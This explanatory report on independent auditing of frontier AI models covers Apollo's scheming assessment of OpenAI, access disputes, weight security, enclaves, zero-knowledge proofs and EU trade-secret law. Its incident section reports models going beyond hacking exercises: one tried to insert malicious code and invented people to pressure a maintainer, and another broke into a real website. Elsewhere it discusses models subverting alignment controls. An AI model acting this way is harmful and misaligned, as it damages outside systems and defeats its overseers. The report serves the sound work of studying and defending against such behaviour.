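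The second restriction could matter a great deal. Apollo argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations detected 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% from an internal one. The public report could include the first figure but not the second. Readers might conclude that the evaluations work well, even though they missed most of the deceptive answers from the newer and possibly more dangerous model.

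Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious of the four. It builds on Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which argues that a developer must be able to make four claims in order to continue safely. Subversion here means an attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The claims are that

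- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- no model has attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim covers everything the models have done inside the company, so it takes a lot of evidence. Suppose Apollo examined n randomly chosen sessions of internal use and found no subversion. If its methods would recognise a share d of real attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of

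rate ≈ 3 / (n × d)

With 30,000 sessions and perfect detection, this is 1 attempt in 10,000 sessions. If Apollo would recognise only half of the attempts, it is 1 in 5,000. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if Apollo could not have recognised it. Apollo would also need to draw the sessions itself from a complete list, because the formula would not apply if OpenAI chose them.

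OpenAI and Apollo Research had already worked together on several studies before their pilot. For its first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described this access as "scoped". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo also said the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

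The disagreement became public in early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced and too little to assess the four claims.

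The two sides disagree about whether the narrow scope is the whole assessment or only its beginning. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI planned to add more later, and the November announcement described Apollo's work in two stages. But Apollo has only four months, so even a temporary restriction would limit a good part of the assessment. On 5 December, Faisal reported that the talks were still going on.

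If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could test the first claim for one part of one model's training. It might find that this part rewarded subversion, which would be important. But if it found nothing, it could not conclude that the rest of the training was sound, let alone that no model had attempted subversion during internal use.

The dispute also shows one advantage of these pilots over a confidential audit, because Apollo Research could complain publicly about its access. It calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, readers of the eventual report might never have known that anyone had wanted a wider assessment.

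### Who decides what the public reads

A company may be able to keep an auditor's findings from the public even if it can't change them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

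A company's right to block publication limits what readers can learn, even from honest reports. Suppose a company commissions ten evaluations, of which eight are favourable, and blocks the other two. The public then sees only the eight favourable reports, which may all be accurate but together give the wrong impression. Readers can't tell that any are missing unless the auditors can at least announce that they did the work.

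Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts OpenAI more. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The distinction may be hard to enforce, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding is often confidential. If Apollo reports that training rewarded subversion but has to remove the examples, readers must trust Apollo's finding without seeing that evidence.

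Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information in a formal statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to make a statement, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, since an employee may misremember or know only part of what happened. But it also gives the company control over some of the most useful evidence, such as an engineer's account of a test whose results nobody wrote down.

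Companies also want time to respond. One of the seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September is time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the report describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn that the company had missed the flaw. Brundage and colleagues also accept that companies may fix problems before an audit report comes out, and they want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. An auditor can allow time for repairs and still inform readers by reporting the original problem, the repair and the date of each.

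Partly because access terms differ so much, evaluators have begun to standardise how they disclose them. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. Such disclosures let readers compare assessments, though they don't improve the access itself.

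### Wording a conclusion that rests on the owner's word

Almost every audit at these levels relies on at least one company claim that the auditor didn't verify. The auditor can still reach a useful conclusion if it identifies those claims in its report.

Suppose the lender's auditor has tested a copy of the scoring model and found no effect of postcode, and the lender says that this copy makes all its decisions. It would be wrong to report that "the lender's decisions do not depend on postcode". The auditor could instead write:

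> We tested the model file that the lender gave us on 3 March. Changing the postcode altered none of 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, so it probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. The lender told us that it uses this file for all its lending decisions, but we did not verify this.

The first two sentences are the auditor's findings, and they remain true even if the lender lied. The auditor has to trust the lender only when applying findings about the file to real applicants. If the auditor later replays logged decisions and checks some of them against applicants' letters, it can replace the last sentence with a description of that check.

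Brundage and colleagues give example conclusions for each level. At AAL-1, the auditor reports that it found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability in three weeks of queries. At AAL-2, it reports that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one model. Neither conclusion extends to the company's other models. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" is also much weaker than "the model cannot do this". How much weaker depends on how hard the auditor looked, so a report should describe the search as well as its result.

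A formal statement by the company deserves more weight than a remark in a meeting, because a named person can be held to it, but that person may still be wrong. If a director states that no undisclosed training runs exist, the auditor should report who made the statement, how they could have known, and whether anything the auditor saw supports or contradicts it. A director who has checked the computing records is a better source than one who has asked a few colleagues.

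The auditor should also explain in the report how much depends on each of the company's statements. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader who distrusts OpenAI's test scores can discount the conclusion accordingly. If the company's statement is the only support for a conclusion, the auditor should report that conclusion as the company's claim, not as a finding of the audit.

Finally, the auditor should list the questions it could not answer and explain why. Apollo says both of its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. An assessment could turn up no subversion during internal use because the auditor checked the records and found none, or because OpenAI did not provide them, and only the first case is evidence about the models.

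## Can deeper access be given without leaking the model?

AI companies have a serious security reason to keep auditors away from a model's weights. The weights are a file, and a thief who copies it has the whole model, with no way for the company to recall the copy.

Someone who stole the weights would also escape the company's safeguards. They could tamper with the model in private until it gave harmful answers, as Hossain and colleagues did with public models, and the company couldn't stop them by banning an account.

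Each auditor with access is another person a rival or a foreign government could bribe, threaten or trick, and each remote interface is another system to break into. An audit firm that works for several AI companies would be an especially attractive target.

Testing can also be dangerous even if nobody steals anything. Auditors often ask the company to switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst the model can do. In the summer of 2026, several models being tested this way attacked real systems.

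### Incidents during outside tests

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI had been running a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with 122 runs across seven models. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions in 10 runs that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

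In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) published its own account of this incident and a second one at Irregular, a security firm that tests its models. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target in one test shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, and then found and used login details for it. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls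 on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu.

In response, OpenAI announced a review of how it identifies high-risk tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them, and it could resume most of its work.

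These incidents are a good argument for stricter rules on tests in which a model can act on the internet, but a much weaker one against giving auditors the weights. The models did damage, or tried to, by using tools, and an auditor can study a model's activations or gradients without giving it any tools.

Companies run the same risk even without outside auditors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests of models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI has since moved such work to offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

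### How much risk does an audit add?

An AI company already trusts some of its staff with the weights. If each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 500 employees have access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4.9% a year. Adding six auditors who are as trustworthy as the employees raises it by less than 0.06 percentage points. If each auditor were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the six would add about 0.6 points. These figures are invented, but they show that a few auditors add little risk when hundreds of employees have the same access. At a company where only ten people have access to the weights, six auditors would raise the risk by a much larger proportion.

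This assumes that auditors work under the same controls as the company's staff. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk for some secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. But they doubt that a company could enforce its rules on auditors as firmly as on its own employees without legal support. A new remote interface adds a further risk, because outsiders can attack it too.

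Customers can also use ordinary queries to copy much of what a model can do. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Later that month OpenAI posted an article on its *Security* page about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

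Sources disagree about how much the copying achieves. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A company that offers its model to the public is already exposed to some copying through distillation, and a black-box audit adds almost nothing to that risk. Stolen weights are worse because they are an exact copy that works immediately, whereas a distilled model is imperfect and takes time and computing power to train.

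The objection is much weaker for the lender. A simple credit model may have only 21 numbers, and queries can reveal them anyway. The lender's file of past applicants needs more protection because it contains their personal data.

### Keeping the weights on the owner's machines

The table compares four safeguards. None of them requires the weights to leave the company, and a company can combine them.

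| Safeguard | What the auditor can still do | What the auditor must trust the owner to do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface that runs the auditor's code on the weights | Almost any white-box test, including fine-tuning | Run the code on the real model and return the real results | Weights that someone can calculate from the results |
| Mock model for writing tests, which the owner then runs on the real one | Tests planned in advance | Supply a realistic mock, and run the tests unchanged | The model's structure, and whatever the final results reveal |
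| Secure room at the company | Explore freely and follow up surprises | Load the real model on the room's computers | What auditors remember or smuggle out |
| Tiered clearance | Whatever each person's role requires | Grant clearance fairly | The same material, but through fewer people |

A company can give an auditor de facto white-box access through an interface that runs the auditor's code on the company's servers and returns only the results. Some customers already use a simple version of this when they fine-tune a company's model without receiving its weights. Companies can also share selected internal information. For example, METR and Apollo Research have been able to read the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

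An auditor could use a program to steal parts of the model. For example, a program that reports an average approval rate could hide a few weights in the later decimal places. The company may therefore want to read the code before running it, which would also reveal what the auditor is looking for. Casper and colleagues say that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is an open research problem. They also see a need for a process to settle disputes when a company objects to a request.

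The lender could give the auditor a mock model with the same inputs and structure as the real one, but trained on invented applicants. With full access to the mock, the auditor could write and debug a test for postcode effects. The lender would then run the finished test on the real model. This works well for questions the auditor can specify in advance, but less well for finding unexpected problems, because the mock won't contain the real model's flaws and the auditor has to submit another test for each new idea.

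The auditor can work directly with the weights in a secure room at the company's offices. Other industries already pay for on-site inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a "clean room" whose computers have no outside network connection, no working clipboard or external drives, and no way to capture the screen or export data. The system logs everything the auditors do.

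Casper and colleagues expect secure rooms to be more flexible than interfaces and less likely to let someone reconstruct the model. But a dishonest company could use the logs to see which problems the auditor is close to finding. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only if it suspected a leak.

*Tiered clearance.* Not everyone on an audit team needs the weights. In Gomez and colleagues' scheme, general auditors read policies and personnel records through the company's normal systems, and only technical evaluators enter the clean room. The company can also limit how long someone has access and how many queries they can send. Apollo Research, for example, had rate-limited access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. Gomez and colleagues wrote the scheme for companies' internal auditors, but it could work for external auditors too. Its main weakness is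 that a company that controls clearance can keep out an auditor who asks awkward questions.

### How results can reveal the weights

Keeping the model file on the company's servers doesn't protect it if an auditor can calculate its contents from the results. If an interface returned an activation of 0.5 and its product with a weight, −0.45, the auditor could divide the product by the activation to get the weight, −0.9. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing such products may allow someone to reconstruct the model, whereas sharing a small subset of the weights themselves is unlikely to be a significant risk.

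Sums can reveal the weights too. Take a neuron that adds up two activations multiplied by secret weights w₁ and w₂. An auditor who sees the activations and the total for two different texts might have these equations:

2w₁ + w₂ = −0.3

w₁ + w₂ = −0.6

Subtracting the second from the first gives w₁ = 0.3, so w₂ must be −0.9.

Recovering the weights of a neuron with 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 equations. A language model computes a new set of activations for every word or piece of a word it reads, so a document of about 3,000 words could supply them all. The same document would also work for every other neuron in the layer. If the layer has 4,096 neurons, the auditor could recover nearly 17 million weights. Rounding would make the results less exact, and some equations might duplicate others, but a longer document would help with both.

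The company can prevent the model from being copied by limiting how much data leaves its servers. A thief needs roughly a billion numbers to calculate a billion unknown weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the interface releases at most 10 megabytes a day, copying the model would take 14,000 days, or about 38 years. Even a copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take more than nine years.

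Most audit results fit within such a limit, because a test score or an approval rate is only a few digits. An auditor who wants to train a probe on many activations can do so on the company's machines and take away only the finding. But a limit on volume can't protect small secrets, such as the lender's 21 numbers or a clever trick from an AI company's training code.

### Secure hardware that signs its results

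The safeguards so far mostly protect the owner. An auditor who submits code through an interface still can't tell whether the company ran it on the real model or made up the results. *Attestation* helps with both this problem and leaks. It uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The chip that runs the enclave can sign a statement about which program is inside.

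Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for an audit in which neither side trusts the other. Applied to the lender, it would work like this:

1. The enclave starts up with a published program. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The lender and the auditor each check the signature and the fingerprint.
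3. The lender encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its test applications, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only a total, such as an approval gap of 10 points.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and a public log stores it.

The lender never sees the test applications, so it can't prepare answers to them or save them for the next audit. The auditor never sees the model. Later, the lender can run the same model in an enclave for its customers, and the chip can confirm with each decision that it came from the audited model.

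Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclave was slow and expensive because it could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

| Hardware | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
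| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. At these rates, a test of 500,000 tokens would take about three days and cost $29, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. An auditor can easily afford that for a model of this size. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price. But the secure GPUs they considered could not yet work together, so the model had to fit on a single GPU, which ruled out the largest models.

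They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. It correctly answered 51% of questions on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the less compressed version on the GPU. An auditor would have to consider whether results for the compressed model also hold for the one customers use.

Both sides have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. An AI company that designs its own chips would in effect be vouching for itself. Researchers have also broken into enclaves, for example by exploiting the physical side effects of a computation. The two sides can run the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a reader can choose whose signature to trust. But this makes theft easier, because a thief has to break only one of the enclaves to get the model.

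### Proving the approval gap without showing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* requires no special hardware. It lets the lender convince the auditor that a statement about its model is true while revealing nothing else about the model. The statement might be that the approval gap is at most 5 points on a given list of 2,000 applications.

The lender first publishes a commitment to its weights. It then scores all 2,000 applications, counts the approvals in each group and compares the two rates. It rewrites this calculation as a long list of equations in which the weights are secret values. The proof must show that the lender knows weights that satisfy every equation and match the commitment.

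The auditor doesn't have to go through the equations one by one. In the widely used type of proof that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the lender encodes the calculation as a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 1 but far longer. A false calculation would produce a different polynomial from a correct one. Two different polynomials of degree d can be equal at no more than d values of x. So if the lender has to commit to its polynomial first, a check at one random value will almost certainly expose a lie:

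P(lie goes unnoticed) ≤ d / (number of possible values of x)

With a degree of one billion and 10⁷⁶ possible values, the chance is at most 1 in 10⁶⁷. The lender mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the check doesn't reveal the weights.

Such a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried their system, ZKAudit, on a small recommendation model and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier for phones with about 3.5 million weights. Proving that the developer had correctly carried out a single training step on a single image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on how precise the arithmetic was. Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. At those proving speeds, proving one pass through 10,000 images would take between 5 and 38 days on a single machine.

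Once the developer has proved the training, answering smaller questions costs less. Checking the make-up of a dataset of about 1,000 images cost $108. Checking whether a recommendation system was hiding an item, with a margin of error of one percentage point, cost $10.59. Measuring how a change in the training inputs would affect the system's recommendations cost $8,456, because it required proving the training twice. ZKAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's structure.

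*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also describes proofs for other stages, such as preparing the data. But Llama 3.1 8B, which ran in an enclave, has more than 2,000 times as many weights as MobileNet v2, and Schnabl and colleagues consider proofs of a model's outputs orders of magnitude slower than their own method. So for now, proofs are realistic for a lender with a small model, while secure hardware is more practical for language models.

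Both methods also depend on cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is not yet clear whether the weaknesses affect either method.

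### What a valid proof can still hide

A proof that the gap is at most 5 points on 2,000 applications doesn't show what the gap is for other applicants. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims. If the insurer knows the test cases before it commits to a model, it can build one that handles those cases correctly and rejects almost everything else, and the proof would still be valid. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit's data and less than 30% on new cases of the same kind.

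The auditor can't reliably catch this by checking whether the training data resembles the audit data, because Luck and colleagues prove that an owner can make the two look alike under a range of statistical tests. They reviewed nine published systems for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable, though some of the papers gave too little detail to be sure. The cryptography in these systems works as intended, but it proves a narrower claim than the one the auditor wants to verify.

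The remedy is for the lender to commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample of applications. The lender can't tailor its model to cases it hasn't seen, so the auditor can use results on the sample to estimate how the model treats other applicants, within the usual margin of error. For the same reason, the auditor needs a new sample for each audit and can't rely on public test sets.

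Even with a fresh sample, the proof covers only the property tested. A model could pass the test for an approval gap and still penalise certain postcodes, if something else in the model cancels out the effect on the two groups. To detect this, the auditor would have to think of asking for a separate proof about postcodes. Auditors who don't yet know what they are looking for, like AISI's team in the sandbagging game, need to explore the model, which they can do in a secure room but not with a proof.

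The lender could also get a fair model certified and then use a different one for its customers. To rule this out, it would have to give each applicant a further proof that the decision came from the certified model. Two of the three systems that withstood Luck and colleagues' attack keep running checks of this kind after deployment. One of them, FairProof, tests whether a model treats similar people alike.

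## Can an owner refuse access to protect trade secrets?

A secure room can stop an auditor from copying the lender's model, but not from learning how it works, so the lender may still object that its method is a trade secret. If no law, court order or contract requires the lender to give an auditor access, it can refuse for any reason. The objection matters when somebody has a legal claim to see the model, or when lawmakers are deciding who should have such a claim.

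The trade-secret objection combines three worries. The lender may fear that showing its method to an auditor will end the method's legal protection, that the auditor will pass it to a rival, or that the published report will reveal it.

### What trade-secret law protects

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). US federal law uses a similar test.

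The coefficients of the lender's model could qualify as a trade secret, but not the fact that it considers income, because every lender does. The owner also has to identify the secret precisely, and European courts routinely reject claims that cover "all company information".

Margoni and King doubt that a large training set gathered from public web pages would usually qualify as a trade secret, since anyone in the field could collect the same pages. The developer's instructions for choosing the pages might qualify, as might a private collection of labelled medical images. In *Trade secrets in the AI era*, Maienza makes the developers' case that their competitive edge often lies in how they train a system rather than in its source code, and that they increasingly rely on secrecy alongside patents or instead of them.

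Trade-secret law forbids others to steal secret information or break a promise to keep it confidential. It doesn't stop a rival from working out the same method independently, and it doesn't exempt the holder from inspection. The EU Trade Secrets Directive allows any disclosure that EU or national law requires or permits.

### Does showing a secret to an auditor destroy it?

The owner's best argument is that a leak is irreversible. If an auditor posted the lender's coefficients online, the lender could sue, but its competitors would still have them. A lender that showed its model to many people without conditions might also fail the "reasonable steps" test. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential.

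An owner can share a secret without losing protection if the recipient has a duty of confidence. The lender's analysts, software suppliers and lawyers already know parts of its method, and their contracts forbid them from passing it on. These contracts are among the reasonable steps the law requires an owner to take to keep a secret.

The EU's AI Act requires official inspectors to protect trade secrets, including source code, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The duty covers the Commission, national authorities, certifiers and anyone else who helps apply the Act, but it has exceptions, such as for whistleblowing. The members of the EU's Scientific Panel, who can evaluate models for the Commission, each signed a declaration of confidentiality before starting work, according to the European Commission.

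None of this guarantees that an auditor will keep the secret, so the lender can reasonably insist on a signed agreement and a short list of people allowed access. But the secret does not lose its protection as soon as an auditor reads it.

### Could auditors take ideas to a rival?

For an AI company, this is probably the most serious of the three worries. Suppose a company has spent $50 million on experiments and found that one way of ordering its training data works and nine others don't. An auditor who read the results could save a rival much of that money with a single sentence. Unlike a copy of the weights, that sentence would leave no trace on the network. The auditor might not notice using what they had learned, and the company would struggle to prove that they had.

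Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce this risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose AI models. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security.

The regulation sets no waiting period before such an expert can join a rival, although the duty of secrecy continues after the work ends. An accused company may also hire lawyers and experts to read unredacted documents in the case file, which may contain other firms' secrets. The regulation requires them to tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end.

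An audit contract could copy that rule or bar auditors from working for rivals for a year. But few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them would turn down a contract that limited their next job.

The owner can also withhold secrets that are irrelevant to the audit. An auditor who wants to know whether training rewarded deception needs the training data and the scoring rules, but probably not the company's method for making its chips run 20% faster. A dishonest owner could call awkward files irrelevant, so one member of the audit team could review the withheld material and check that the others don't need it.

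### Would the published findings reveal the method?

An auditor's published findings could reveal trade secrets if the auditor wrote carelessly. For example, if the auditor of a lender's model reported that postcode lowers an applicant's log-odds by 0.9 in 12 named districts, rivals would learn part of the lender's formula. If the auditor instead reported that changing the postcode altered 6% of decisions, the public would learn what it needs to know and rivals would learn very little.

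If the problem is in a training method that is a trade secret, the auditor may have to describe the method to explain the problem. The auditor can then give the regulator the full account and the public a shorter one.

Owners may also claim trade secrecy too broadly. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by calling a system's basic functions proprietary. Margoni and King see a similar risk in the Act's phrase "confidential business information", which a company might apply to almost any dataset or working method.

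Under its regulation, the Commission can require a company in formal proceedings to justify secrecy for each document or part of a document, and to supply a redacted version with a short description of what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. The Commission can also disclose a real secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but must first give the company a week to object.

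### Who decides whether the claim is valid?

In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 on a case similar to the lender's. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. When the customer asked how the check worked, the credit agency cited trade secrets.

Margoni and King report that the court rejected blanket claims of secrecy. A company that relies on a trade secret has to show the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

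The case arose under data protection law. Margoni and King argue that the same approach should apply to the AI Act. The company would have to prove that secrecy is necessary, and an authority would give reasons for its decision. The court has not yet confirmed this reading of the Act. They also point out that, without such a procedure, courts usually examine a trade-secret claim only after someone sues, which favours the side with more money and information.

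### The order of inspection in the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, an owner can't refuse inspectors access to its model simply because the model is secret, but inspectors must often try less intrusive methods first. The table summarises three routes, based on the European Commission's texts of *Article 74*, *Annex VII* and *Article 92*. Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that police products on sale, and notified bodies are organisations that certify some products before sale.

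| Inspector | What it can see first | What it can request later | Condition for the later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, for high-risk systems | Documentation, and the data used for training, validation and testing | Source code | It needs the code to assess compliance, and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
| Notified body, for high-risk systems that need certification | Technical documentation and the same kinds of data; it can also demand or run further tests | The trained model, including its parameters (weights) | All other reasonable means have been exhausted and proved insufficient |
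| Commission, for general-purpose models | Documents and information | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | For a compliance check, the information was insufficient; for an investigation of systemic risk, no such condition |

The first two inspectors must give reasons for the later request. The Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, as well as the fines for refusing.

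The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but lets the provider assess its own compliance, so the lender would not need a notified body. The national authority that already supervises the lender as a financial institution would normally inspect it. That authority could see the training data without first proving that the documents were inadequate, but to see the source code, it would have to show that the earlier checks had not settled the question. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, though Annex VII does.

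This order protects an honest owner from unnecessary intrusion, but it could help a dishonest one. If the lender left refusals out of its file and wrote its documents to match, the authority would have no obvious reason to call the file insufficient. The authority would do better to compare the file with outside records early, because a single unexplained mismatch would justify seeking more access.

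### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules these inspectors would check are not yet in force, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the requirements for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list will apply from 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

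A national authority therefore can't yet demand the lender's source code to check compliance with those requirements. Even after December 2027, the requirements will apply to a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly. The lender could avoid such a demand for years by not making significant changes to its present model's design.

The same amendment gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose AI, stronger powers over certain AI systems. These systems include most of those whose developer also trained the underlying general-purpose model, such as a company's own chatbot. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep documents and provide access to its system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as a move towards stronger central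 enforcement. However, officials can enter only premises in the EU, and the largest American AI companies do much of their work elsewhere.

### Access to general-purpose models

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the strongest in the Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can ask for access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may extend to everything the company's own employees can see. The company must not impose restrictions that would seriously impede the evaluation.

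The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would show what the inspectors are looking for.

Officials and appointed experts could thus have deeper access than the voluntary assessors now working with OpenAI. But the Commission has to choose to use this power, and it needs staff with the skills to do so. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

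The first real test may come from the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident at Anthropic, whose model got into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

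Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not yet forced either company to open a model to inspectors.

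The companies may have a better defence in the AI Act's exemption for research than in trade secrecy, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no right to the records of those tests, even if it would keep them confidential.

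### Platforms and American states

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms and search engines, which must pay for their annual audits and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors have to keep what they learn confidential, but this duty must not interfere with the audit. A platform can remove confidential passages from the public version of the audit report, but it must then send the complete report to the authorities and explain what it removed.

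The Commission can also inspect a platform's premises and order it to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. Approved researchers can apply for data too. If a platform objects that a request would expose trade secrets, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose.

American states have only begun to regulate audits of frontier AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws passed in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and helped with several.

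- *Illinois.* SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication.
- *California.* SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered auditors. These two laws regulate who may audit, but do not oblige a developer to admit anyone.
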